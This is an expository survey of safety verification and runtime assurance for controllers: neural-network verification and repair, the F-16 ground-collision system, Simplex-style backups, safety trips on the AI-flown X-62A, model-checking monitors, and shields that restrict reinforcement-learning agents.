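Most of the looseness in the bounds came from the equations of motion, so on all the competition problems CLIPPER's rule for choosing splits picked only the state of the system and never a unit in the network. In the simple car's network, only seven of the 500 units could be either on or off over the relevant range of states. The others were fixed, so they did not need splitting.

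How engineers train a network also affects how easy it is to verify. Two of the problems use the same robot, the same task and networks of the same size, but one network was trained to be robust to disturbed inputs. CORA needed 265 seconds for the ordinary network and 7 seconds for the robust one.

Cameras make the problem much larger, because the environment model must also include what the camera would show. In one benchmark for emergency braking, a second neural network generates an image for each distance to the obstacle. Cai, Fan and Bak (2025) divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and could not show whether 3,868 of them were safe. For such cells, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett first check, without using either network, whether drag alone would stop the car before it reached the obstacle. If so, the cell is safe whatever the camera shows.

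Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) drop the assumption of perfect sensors in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. One of their examples is an aircraft that taxis along a centre line and uses a wing-mounted camera to estimate how far it has strayed. They assume that the error in the estimate takes the worst possible value at every moment, up to a stated limit. If that limit is too small, fog or glare could produce an error that the proof doesn't cover. But with a very large limit, the proof may fail for a controller that is safe in practice.

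### Repairing a controller after a failed proof

When a proof fails, it may be hard to know which decision to change. Blocking the last action before a collision is often useless, because by then a car may be going too fast for any action to help. Retraining the network may remove one fault and introduce another.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches for where to intervene. It calculates forwards until it finds a possible violation, then looks for a different action at that point. If no action helps, it goes back one step and tries again. Once it has a repair for every violation, it looks for a single controller that combines these repairs and changes as little else as possible. It then checks the new controller in the same way.

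The method works for controllers that divide the possible states into a finite number of cells and take the same action everywhere within a cell. This division is similar to Bak and Tran's rounding, except that the designers build it into the controller from the start, so the proof applies to the controller that actually runs.

In one test, a controller for a small car showed no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 simulated runs, but the safety proof failed because of a possible collision after three steps. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether the danger was real but rare, or came from overestimating the reachable states. The program repaired the controller in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells, and the proof then succeeded.

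In another test, a car had to avoid hitting a slower one ahead. The program repaired all five controllers the researchers had trained, and in each case it found an invariant, so the safety guarantee has no time limit. This took 19 seconds on average when the researchers gave the program only the definition of a collision, and 2 seconds when they also gave it the exact set of states from which a collision is unavoidable, such as being close behind the other car and approaching fast.

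With that set, the program only had to check one step ahead, because a car is safe as long as no action takes it into the set. A property of single inputs and outputs, like the ones Katz and colleagues checked, can therefore be enough to keep a system safe forever, if it forbids every action that leads into the set. But someone has to work out the set from how the cars move. It depends on how hard the car behind can brake, so it is larger on an icy road.

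## Monitoring in flight with a backup controller (the F-16 ground-collision system)

Kresse and colleagues could repair an unsafe controller because a program could rewrite it cell by cell. This method doesn't work when the controller is a human pilot, and it would be hard to apply to a very large neural network. Engineers can instead leave the controller as it is, monitor the aircraft, and have a simple program take over before a crash becomes unavoidable. The US Air Force has flown F-16s with such a system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), since 2014.

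### Taking control at the last moment

A hard turn in a fighter can drain enough blood from the pilot's head to cause fainting. Pilots can also lose track of which way is up, or concentrate so hard on a target that they don't notice the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The company developed the ground-collision system with the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and NASA.

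Auto GCAS carries a digital map of the terrain. While the pilot flies, the system uses the aircraft's position, speed and known performance to predict the path of one fixed recovery manoeuvre, a roll to wings-level followed by a 5 g pull-up. It does nothing until that path would only just clear the ground, then flies the manoeuvre and gives control back to the pilot. The pilot can override it at any point.

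The military aviation site Fighter Sweep describes how Auto GCAS saved a student pilot. The aircraft passed 10,800 ft in a 55-degree dive at 613 knots as the instructor called for the student to pull up. Just under two seconds later, during the instructor's next call, the system began the recovery at 8,760 ft and 652 knots.

The system waits so long because fighter pilots fly low and fast on purpose. Engineers call an unnecessary or premature activation a nuisance, and *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) notes that nuisances disrupt the pilot's work and damage trust in the system. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists requirements for Auto GCAS that address nuisances. The terrain map must be accurate enough to avoid them, and the system must not activate during landings. The pilot must also be able to turn the system off, which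 makes nuisances a safety problem too, since a pilot who has had too many may fly without protection.

### Lives saved, and crashes outside its reach

On 2 December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division said that Auto GCAS had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Israel will soon install the system on its own F-16s. AFRL's undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither count includes F-22s. The EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s, including one whose pilot became disoriented over Alaska in June 2020.

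Counting a save means judging what would have happened without Auto GCAS, but in some cases there is little doubt. Popular Science describes two pilots who fainted over a Nevada test range. The system engaged about 2,600 ft above the ground in one case and 4,000 ft in the other, and both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped complete it.

According to AFRL, the system can prevent 98% of pilot deaths from ground collisions. But a quarter of F-16 pilot deaths have other causes, and so do about three-quarters of aircraft losses, by Lockheed Martin's figures. In 2023 an F-16C crashed in a South Korean field after it partially lost power (Cohen, 2024, *Power outage downed US F-16 jet in 2023 crash in South Korea*). Auto GCAS can pull the aircraft up, but it can't restore power. The requirements also forbid it to act when a subsystem that supports it has failed, during aerial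 refuelling, at very low speed, or when the nose is too high relative to the airflow.

Other aircraft crashed before they had the system. Taiwan lost an F-16V at sea in January 2026 and then wrote to the US Air Force's chief of staff asking for faster installation. Taiwan and the US were testing the new flight software by October, according to 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026). The US Navy and Marine Corps have conceded that the technology could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 crashes and plan to install it, according to AIAA's *Navy and Marines Corps Set to Install Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025).

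### The Simplex architecture and the recoverable set

Auto GCAS fits the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s and Sha explained in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). An untrusted controller normally runs the system and can be as complicated as its designers like. A trusted fallback controller is simple enough to verify, and a switching rule determines which of the two has control. In the F-16, the untrusted controller is the pilot. One of Sha's examples was the Boeing 777, whose advanced flight controller has a backup based on the control laws of the older 747.

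Engineers now usually call this approach runtime assurance. It suits pilots and neural networks because the proof only has to allow for the worst they could do before the next check, so nobody has to predict what they will do over a whole flight.

The switching rule depends on the recoverable set, which contains every state from which the fallback controller would keep the system safe from then on if it took over. A state can be currently safe and still lie outside this set. For example, an aircraft in a steep dive close to the ground hasn't hit anything yet, but no pull-up can save it.

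A simplified flight model gives an idea of the height a recovery needs. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues used this one for a safety system described below. With the wings level, height *H* and pitch angle θ change as

dH/dt = V sin θ

dθ/dt = (g/V)(N − cos θ)

where *V* is the airspeed and *N* is the load factor, the number of *g* that the pilot feels. If *V* and *N* stay constant, dividing the first equation by the second and integrating gives the height lost in pulling out of a dive at angle θ:

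(V²/g) × ln((N − cos θ)/(N − 1))

In the student's dive, at 652 knots (1,100 ft/s) and 55 degrees, a 5 g pull-up loses about 3,800 ft and a 3 g pull-up about 7,300 ft, so the recoverable set depends on the fallback as well as the aircraft. The true losses are higher because the aircraft also needs time to roll level and build up g.

In that dive the aircraft loses 900 ft every second. If the system checked only once a second, it would have to take over at 4,700 ft above the ground, and earlier still if the pilot might steepen the dive. In general, the untrusted controller should stay in charge only if every state it could reach before the next check is recoverable. Outside the set of recoverable states, the fallback can no longer guarantee safety. The braking robot's extra metre is the same kind of allowance, covering the distance the robot travels between checks.

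### Checking the fallback's plan instead of the fallback

In the original scheme, engineers must verify the fallback in advance and work out its recoverable set, which is hard if the best available fallback is itself a neural network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood and colleagues, 2021) replaces this verification with a check during operation.

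At each step, the untrusted controller proposes a command, and the fallback proposes a complete plan for what to do after that command. The plan must end in a state where the system can remain safe indefinitely. A checker predicts the result of the command followed by the plan. If the whole sequence is safe, the system carries out the command and stores the plan. If not, it carries out the last stored plan, which has already passed the check.

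Suppose the robot is 8 m from the obstacle on the dry road, still moving at 10 m/s. The untrusted controller proposes to cruise for another 0.1 s, after which the fallback would brake fully. The robot would begin braking at 7 m and need 6.25 m to stop, so the checker accepts. At 7 m the untrusted controller proposes to cruise again, but the checker rejects this because it would leave only 6 m for braking. The robot instead follows the stored plan, braking at once and stopping 0.75 m from the obstacle.

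The fallback may also make mistakes. If its plan is to accelerate towards the obstacle, the checker rejects it too, and the robot brakes earlier than necessary. Mehmood and colleagues proved that the system stays safe as long as it starts with a safe plan, and they tested it in simulation on groups of F-16s whose neural-network controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands.

The checker still has to predict motion correctly and finish before the next step. On ice, a checker that assumes a braking rate of 8 m/s² would accept the same plans, and the robot would hit the obstacle. The method removes the need to trust either controller, but it depends as much as before on the environment model.

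### A safety filter with a proof, tested in flight

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report flights with a related design on the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experiments. Their system, Guardrails, also predicts a backup manoeuvre during flight, in this case a level turn through 180 degrees. But it mixes the pilot's commands with those of the backup instead of switching between them. The backup's share is

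e^(−βh)

where *h* is the smallest safety margin on the predicted backup path, counted as zero if it is negative, and β is a positive number that the designers choose. At the edge of the recoverable set *h* is zero, and the backup has full control. Well inside the set the share is close to zero, so the pilot flies almost freely.

In September 2024 a human pilot flew 14 tests over five flights and tried to break the limits. The limits included a floor of 18,700 ft, a ceiling of 22,700 ft, a boundary line on the map and a maximum load of 4 *g*. The aircraft never crossed the line or left the permitted heights, but the load exceeded its limit by fractions of a *g*. The filter's commands stayed within the limit, but the filter modelled the aircraft as following a command with a simple lag, whereas the real control system is more complicated and overshoots.

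The overshoot was harmless, and an extra margin would remove it, but it shows that a proved limit can fail when the aircraft differs from the model. The model also leaves out wind. Singletary and colleagues defend such simple models by citing work on drones and walking robots, where filters based on even simpler models have kept the machines safe in practice.

The filter also made the aircraft bob up and down when the pilot pushed against the altitude limits, because control shifted rapidly between pilot and backup. Giving the backup more control near the limits would reduce the bobbing, but Singletary and colleagues chose to leave the pilot with more authority.

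### Learned pilots on the X-62A

AI pilots have flown the X-62A since late 2022 with an older safety system that works in a similar way. According to the aviation news site The Air Current, the aircraft's "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a trip disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a human safety pilot. The system dates from the 1990s, and the engineers left it unchanged when they added machine learning. Bill Gray, chief test pilot at the US Air Force Test Pilot School, said that after a trip the situation still appears to get worse before it slowly improves.

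In 2023 the AI pilots fought mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. The safety pilots never had to use their own switch to disengage the AI, according to AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. This doesn't show how often the automatic trips disengaged it. Shield AI, which supplied some of the agents, describes further limits in *Autonomy for the World*, including a minimum altitude of 10,000 ft, and gives the aim as "near-zero safety violations".

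In the latest published results, from April 2026, an AI agent flew 27 intercepts of a T-38 training jet in eight flights (Ryan 2026, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*). It steered by live data from an infrared sensor. The AI also locked onto the targets, which people had done in the earlier dogfights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. A parallel programme tested rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their operators. Kohler's official account, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, gives no results for those rules.

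Learned pilots have flown under a Simplex-style scheme, but its last resort was a human. The September 2024 tests of the proof-based filter used a human pilot rather than a learned one. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a simulation in which such a filter supervised a neural network flying a model of the X-62A.

In Prince's *The AI Test Force*, James Valpiani, then the school's commandant, says that even very immature software never really puts the aircraft or its crew at risk. The choice of where to fly helps make this possible. At 10,000 ft above the ground, even the student's dive would leave more than 6,000 ft to spare after a 5 g pull-up. The same software and safety trips would have a much smaller recoverable set in a mountain valley.

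### Monitors that test the environment model

The monitors described so far use a model to assess whether the aircraft is in danger, but they do not check the model itself. Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer's *ModelPlex* (2014) derives such a check from the safety proof.

A proof in differential dynamic logic covers every run of the model. Suppose a robot measures its position and speed, then measures them again 0.1 s later. If some run of the model leads from the first measurements to the second, the proof covers what just happened. Otherwise, something happened that the model doesn't allow. ModelPlex converts this check into ordinary arithmetic that a small computer can evaluate, and proves that the conversion is correct.

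For the braking robot, the safety proof needs a braking rate of at least about 5.6 m/s². While the brakes are on and the robot is still moving, the speed must therefore fall by at least 0.56 m/s between checks:

new speed ≤ old speed − 0.56

On the dry road the speed falls by 0.8 m/s, and the test passes. On ice it falls by 0.2 m/s, and the test fails. A similar test on the gap would detect an obstacle that had started to move towards the robot. ModelPlex can also derive a test for the controller's commands, so that an unverified program can drive as long as it issues only commands covered by the proof.

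Nathan Fulton and Platzer used both tests to supervise a learning agent in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018). While the observed motion fits the model, the agent may choose freely among the actions that the proof permits, and Fulton and Platzer proved that it stays safe as it learns. When the motion stops fitting, the proof gives no reason to prefer those actions. The agent may then try others to get back to conditions that the model describes, but it isn't guaranteed to succeed. They tested the method on a simulated car that controlled its distance from the car in front.

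### An alarm that comes too late

For the robot on ice, this alarm comes too late. Suppose it begins to brake 9 m from the obstacle. The test fails a tenth of a second later, but the brakes are already fully on, so the fallback has nothing stronger to offer. The robot's speed at the obstacle follows from

10² − 2 × 2 × 9 = 64 = 8²

so it hits at 8 m/s, exactly as it would have done without the monitor.

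ModelPlex includes a partial remedy, which tests whether the next state would still be safe if the motion differed from the model by up to a stated amount. This gives earlier warning of gradual drift but doesn't help with the ice, because a cruising robot moves the same way on ice as on a dry road.

Tapping the brakes at 30 m would reveal the ice while the robot could still stop, but it measures grip only at that spot. If the road is dry at 30 m and icy from 10 m onwards, the robot passes the brake test and still crashes.

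Auto GCAS largely avoids this problem because its map shows the ground ahead, which doesn't move or react to the aircraft. A monitor can act in time if it has advance information about whatever might make recovery impossible. The map can still be wrong, for instance if someone has built a tall mast since the survey.

### When the system has no safe place to stop

A robot can stop and stay safe as long as nothing runs into it, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so its designers need a motion that is safe to continue. Guardrails uses a level turn. If there is only one straight boundary, the aircraft ends up flying away from it and can keep going. In a closed area, it would eventually reach the other side and have to turn again or fly in circles.

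An aircraft needs space to circle. In the flight model, a level turn has a radius of V²/(g tan φ), where φ is the bank angle. At 700 ft/s and 60 degrees of bank, the radius is about 8,800 ft, so an aircraft flying straight at a boundary must begin its turn at least 1.7 miles away. Fuel also runs out, so circling can only postpone a landing, and the landing needs its own safety argument.

Auto GCAS aims only to get the aircraft away from the ground, and relies on the pilot to fly on. In the two Nevada cases the pilots woke up in time to help. Fighter Sweep notes that a dive from 17,000 ft takes only 15 seconds or so and a pilot can remain incapacitated for much longer, so the aircraft might need more than one recovery. On the X-62A, the safety pilot can fly on after a recovery. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) studied the hazards of a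 proposed formation flight by a neural network, in which a human would also be ready to take over at any time.

### When the monitor's sensors are wrong

A monitor with a faulty sensor can miss a danger or act when there is none. A false 5 g pull-up could injure the crew or cause a collision with another aircraft. This is a good reason for the requirement that Auto GCAS stay inactive when a supporting subsystem has failed. But the requirement also removes this protection when other instruments may have failed too and the pilot is more likely to be disoriented.

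Duplicate sensors help with random faults, but Ariane 5's two identical units failed within a fraction of a second of each other. For ordinary measurement error, Mitsch and Platzer later extended ModelPlex to check whether any state within the sensors' stated accuracy of the readings would fit the model. This avoids false alarms but delays real ones. If the robot's speedometer may be wrong by 0.5 m/s either way, the first two readings on ice could still have come from a road with enough grip. The third reading rules that out, but it comes 0.3 s after braking began, when the robot has already travelled nearly 3 m.

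Some sensors fail because of the same condition that makes the model wrong. If the robot measures its speed from its wheels and the wheels lock on the ice, the reading drops to zero while the robot slides at almost full speed. The test above would pass, since the speed appears to have fallen by far more than 0.56 m/s. The test would detect the error if the model also set a maximum braking rate, because no road could stop the robot in a tenth of a second.

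## Shields that restrict a learning agent's actions

Auto GCAS intervenes only at the last possible moment, when it flies one fixed manoeuvre. A shield usually restricts the agent less, because at every step it removes only the actions that could lead to harm and lets the agent choose freely among the rest.

Researchers developed most shields for reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually changes its behaviour to increase them. Without a shield, an agent may learn to avoid a cliff by falling off it many times, which is harmless in a simulator but would wreck a physical robot.

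The standard description of such an agent's surroundings is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, and a table of probabilities for what happens next. For a robot on a wet floor divided into tiles, the table might give "go east" a 0.9 probability of moving the robot one tile east and a 0.1 probability of making it slide one tile south. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy.

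### Computing a shield by solving a game

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield from a safety property and a simplified model of the environment. One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the inlet valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The agent controls the valve and has to learn which water levels keep the heating bill low.

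They write the property in temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of events:

```
G(level > 0)
G(level < 100)
G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))
G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))
```

G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". The third line requires that if the valve is open now and closed a second later, it stays closed for the two seconds after that. The fourth line is the same rule for opening.

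The model contains only the valve and the possible changes in water level. It leaves out the heater and its costs, because they can't make the tank overflow or run dry.

A program then treats the problem as a game between the environment and the controller. Each second the environment picks any change in level that the model permits, and the controller picks a valve setting. The program computes the winning region, which is the set of states from which the controller can keep the property true forever, whatever the environment does. It starts with all the states that don't themselves violate the property and removes those from which the environment can force the system out of the set at the next step. It repeats this until no more states have to be removed.

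If the valve has to stay open for one more second, the level could reach 100 litres from 98 or above, so the program removes those states. If it has to stay open for two more seconds, the program removes every state from 96 litres up. Opening the valve commits the controller to three seconds, so the shield blocks opening it at 94 litres or above. After the valve closes, 3 litres could drain before it may reopen, so the shield keeps it open until the level reaches 4 litres. The game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

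The finished shield allows an action only if every next state the model permits lies in the winning region. Every state in the region has at least one such action, so the agent always has an allowed action. Alshiekh and colleagues also proved that the shield interferes as little as possible, because it blocks an action only when, under the model, the environment could then force a violation.

A shield can give the agent a list of allowed actions, or it can check the action the agent chooses and replace it if it is unsafe. With the second kind, the agent may never learn to behave safely by itself. If it receives the reward for the replacement action, nothing trains it to stop proposing the unsafe one, and even a penalty doesn't guarantee that it will stop. The shield therefore has to stay in place after training, and its guarantee doesn't apply to the trained policy alone.

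In one experiment, a neural network learned to drive a simulated car around a block in an area 480 pixels square. At each step the car moved 3 pixels and could turn by up to 7.5 degrees, so its smallest turning radius was about 23 pixels. The shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded car, which was still crashing at the end of training.

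In another experiment, the agent played *Seaquest*, an Atari game in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. Shielding prevented every violation and left the agent's performance unchanged. The agent learned from screen images, but the shield took the depth, the oxygen level and the number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. A physical robot would have to get such information from sensors.

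### How a shield differs from a fallback controller

A fallback controller can keep the system safe only from states in its own recoverable set. A shield's winning region includes every state from which some choice of actions would keep the system safe, so it is at least as large as the recoverable set of any fallback that uses the same actions in the same model.

The shield also leaves more decisions to the agent. With the tank at 95 litres and the valve closed, it only stops the agent from opening the valve. But someone has to compute the winning region for every state in advance, whereas Auto GCAS only has to predict one manoeuvre from the aircraft's current position.

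A shield that replaces an action often has several safe alternatives. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) point out that many shields pick one at random or use a fixed fallback. The robot may get stuck as a result, as Polly did when its navigator and unwedger kept turning it back and forth. Their shield simulates several steps ahead, including its own later corrections, and picks the safe action with the best predicted result. In their grid worlds, even a short prediction could be enough to find the best path. They show that the method finds the best safe behaviour if the model is complete, the prediction reaches far enough and the environment doesn't change.

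### Allowing a small risk

The shields described so far block any action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely. On a slippery floor next to a pit, this may rule out almost every action. A probabilistic shield instead allows an action if its risk of causing a violation is below a threshold.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a toolkit that computes such shields. The paper defines the risk of an action as the probability of a violation if the agent takes it and then behaves as safely as possible. If no action in a state has a risk below the threshold, the shield allows only the least risky ones.

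The toolkit was tested in two grid worlds. In the first, an agent had to reach a goal by crossing slippery tiles beside lava. It had a probability of 0.1 of slipping north or south, depending on the tile's tilt. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into the lava. With a threshold of 1% or 0.1%, the shield kept the agent some distance from the lava. Both shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and had only a few accidents. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training.

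In the second grid world, an adversary patrolled a fixed route, and the agent lost a point if the adversary caught it. In the shield's model, the adversary always made the worst possible move for the agent instead of following the route. The threshold was zero. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided the adversary, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid it effectively.

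In both tests, a program generated the shield's model from the grid world's definition, so the model was bound to match the environment. For other environments, someone has to write the model, a task Pranger and Könighofer call a "formidable challenge".

### Why a limit on each step does not limit the run

Suppose a shield allows any action with a risk of at most 1%. The definition of risk assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards, but at the next step the agent may take another 1% risk. If it does so 100 times, and the risks are independent, the probability of at least one violation is

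1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If the model is wrong and the true risk is 5% per step, the probability is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

To keep the total risk over 100 steps below 1%, a shield would have to limit the risk at each step to about 0.01%. This could block a lot of harmless behaviour, because many agents would take a larger risk only once or twice.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) analyses the problem of limiting risk over a whole run. One of its examples amounts to a route with three dangerous crossings, each with a 10% risk. The agent can avoid the first two but not the third. The total risk is 10% if it avoids both, 19% if it uses one of them and 27.1% if it uses both. With a limit of 20% for the run, the shield should allow the second crossing only if the agent avoided the first. A shield that judges each step separately can't do this because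 it has no record of earlier risks.

Keeping a record doesn't solve the whole problem. For example, a coin toss might send the agent into a room on the left or on the right, each with a safe door and a door that leads to disaster. Suppose the probability of disaster must not exceed 50%. An agent that would use the dangerous door in only one room, whichever room that is, stays within the limit, but an agent that would use it in both is certain to meet disaster.

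If the shield blocks an agent heading for the dangerous door in the left room, it may be interfering with an agent that was within the limit. If it lets the agent through, it must block the dangerous door in the right room, and so interfere with an agent that would have used only that door. The right decision depends on what the agent would have done in a room it never entered. Heck and colleagues used an example like this to prove that no shield of this kind can guarantee the limit without interfering with some safe policies.

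They examine several compromises. A pessimistic shield assumes the agent would have taken every possible risk in the situations it didn't meet. This is safe, but in their experiments it blocked as much as a shield that allows no avoidable risk. An optimistic shield assumes the agent would have been as careful as possible in those situations, so the total risk can exceed the limit.

A "saturated" shield guarantees that the agent stays within the limit, and it couldn't allow any additional policy without breaking that guarantee. What it allows is fixed in advance, for example the dangerous door on the left but never the one on the right. Heck and colleagues build towards such a shield while the agent is running. Their online shield at first allows only the safest actions. After each run, it adds the choices that the agent proposed, as long as the worst-case total stays within the limit.

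The shield has to wait until the run is over to make the additions. If it made them immediately, it would allow the dangerous door in the left room, since the total would be only 50%. In a run that went to the right, it would allow the other dangerous door for the same reason, so the agent would meet disaster in every run.

The table gives some of their results for agents that pursued reward and ignored safety. Each cell for a shield shows the risk per run and the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

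| Task | Limit per run | Risk with no shield | Shield allowing no avoidable risk | Shield with a limit per step | Online shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with a pit | 10% | 12.5% | 0%, allowed 2% | 0%, allowed 2% | 10.0%, allowed 20% |
| Power management | 1% | 47.9% | 0%, allowed 77% | 47.9%, allowed 100% | 1.0%, allowed 79% |
| Drone delivery | 20% | 91.2% | 0%, allowed 16% | 13.9%, allowed 92% | 19.7%, allowed 73% |

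In the power-management task, the shield with a limit per step blocked nothing. In the drone task, it stayed within the limit and allowed more than the online shield did, but the method did not guarantee this. Heck and colleagues assume that the designer knows every probability in the Markov decision process exactly.

### Sound and optimal shields when the probabilities are unknown

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, drop that assumption. Their model gives a range for each probability, such as 5% to 15%, and allows for the worst value in that range.

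They call a shield sound if every policy it admits keeps the risk of a violation within the limit, even under the worst-case probabilities. They call it optimal if, for every policy that is safe in the worst case, it admits one that earns as much reward. They prove that their shield is sound, and that it is optimal except for a small loss that depends on how precisely they compute the risks.

This doesn't contradict the impossibility proof by Heck and colleagues, because the agent has to give this shield more information. The agent starts with a risk budget equal to the limit. With each action, it gives the shield a budget for each possible next state. The average of these budgets, weighted by the worst-case probabilities, may not exceed the current budget. Before the coin toss, an agent with a budget of 50% can assign 100% to the left room and nothing to the right, or the reverse. The shield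 can allow either plan, since it receives the plan before the coin lands.

The budget also prevents small risks from building up. An agent with a 1% budget that takes a 1% risk and survives has no budget left, so it must avoid all risk from then on.

To find the ranges, the method tries each action in each state many times in a simulator and counts the results. If a robot slips 10 times in 1,000 attempts, the best estimate is 1%, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. But the guarantee fails if even one range misses its true value, so the method divides the permitted 5% error among all the possible transitions. With 100 transitions, each range may be wrong only 0.05% of the time, and the range for the slip widens to roughly 0.25% to 2.6%. The shield then has to allow for a slip probability of 2.6%. All the true values lie within their ranges with 95% confidence,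 so the safety limit also holds with 95% confidence.

Counting observed transitions can't show that a transition is impossible. If an agent never slips north in 1,000 attempts, the probability of slipping north might be zero or one in 5,000. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the designer knows which transitions are possible, or that every possible transition has a probability no lower than a known minimum. They also assume that the number of safety-relevant states is finite.

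The experiments used between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair. Shields based on ranges always met the safety target, although the test was small, with 15 runs for each of three random seeds. Shields that used only the best estimates often earned high rewards but missed the target when samples were scarce. With very few samples in a slippery version of *Pacman*, the ranges were so wide that no shield could meet the target.

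*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) shows that a shield can also work without an environment model. Its shield uses a learned numerical estimate of the future harm from each action. The paper proves a bound on the average harm, but the bound depends on the estimate's accuracy. The estimate is likely to be least accurate in states that the agent has rarely visited, which may well include the dangerous ones.

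### When the environment does not fit the model

A shield's guarantee holds only if the environment behaves as the shield's model assumes. Suppose a damaged valve lets 3 litres a second into the water tank. The shield still lets the agent open the valve at 93 litres, and if no water flows out, the tank overflows within three seconds.

Alshiekh and colleagues require a shield to work only in environments that fit the model, so their game counts any observation that the model rules out as a win for the controller. From then on every action counts as safe, and the shield therefore stops blocking actions once an observation has shown that the model is wrong. An engineer could use such an observation to trigger an alarm or a fallback controller, as with the model tests that Mitsch and Platzer derived from safety proofs.

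The confidence level of a robust shield doesn't help here either. It accounts for the chance of unrepresentative samples, but if the floor gets wetter after sampling ends, the true probability of slipping may move outside the shield's range.

### Shields that adapt

A shield can learn while it operates. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a train that must stop before a certain point on the track. The controller commands an acceleration *u*, but the train's actual acceleration is θ*u* + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. At first the shield assumes the weakest braking that its bounds on θ and φ allow. As the train measures its actual acceleration, a statistical procedure tightens the bounds, and the shield lets the train brake later.

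The same method would work for the braking robot. Suppose the robot commands a deceleration of 8 m/s² and φ is zero, but at first the designer can guarantee only 25% of the commanded braking. The shield has to assume 2 m/s², so at 10 m/s the robot needs 25 m to stop. If measurements raise the guaranteed share to 80%, the shield can assume 6.4 m/s², which reduces the stopping distance to 7.8 m.

In advance, human experts must choose the form of the equation and state how noisy the measurements are. They must then prove that the controller is safe whenever the bounds are correct, and that each rule for updating the bounds is valid. New information may only make the shield more permissive, so a state that counted as safe is never reclassified as unsafe. This works when the unknown quantity stays fixed. If the robot learns its bounds on a dry road and then drives onto ice, the bounds are wrong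 and the method has no way to loosen them.

In another version, the slope of the track is unknown and varies from place to place. The designer states how much the slope's effect can change per metre, so a measurement at one point also narrows the range of possible slopes nearby. The shield widens this range as the train moves away from that point. A similar shield could handle a road that gradually becomes slippery, but it could handle one that turns to ice within a metre only if the designer had allowed for such a sudden change.

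Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the transition probabilities from the agent's own experience and recompute the shield every 1,000 episodes by default. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states and that the possible transitions are known. They also assume that the environment doesn't change, so the shield adapts as the estimates improve but isn't designed to track a changing environment.

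A cautious shield can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would show the shield is too cautious. For example, if the risk limit is 20% and the data so far put an action's risk between 10% and 30%, the shield blocks the action, so the agent never tries it and the range never narrows. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield on 5% of its steps and pick an action at random. This helped the agent find better routes in some tests, but the shield no longer guarantees safety during training.

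Their shield also looks only a limited number of steps ahead and keeps no record of past risk. In a test called "crossroads", the agent chose between two 100-step roads, one safe and the other more rewarding but with a risk of slipping. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the rewarding road and 40.1% of its runs were unsafe, the same as with no shield. With a lookahead of 100 steps, it took the safe road and had no accidents, but its average reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12.

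In another test, the agent had to visit checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing into it. When the shield looked 6 steps ahead, the average reward was 24.61 and 47.1% of runs were unsafe. With 200 steps, only 1.5% were unsafe, but the reward fell to 1.24. When the shield looked 100 steps ahead and updated every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000, the final policy never crashed but failed at its task, earning −2.32.

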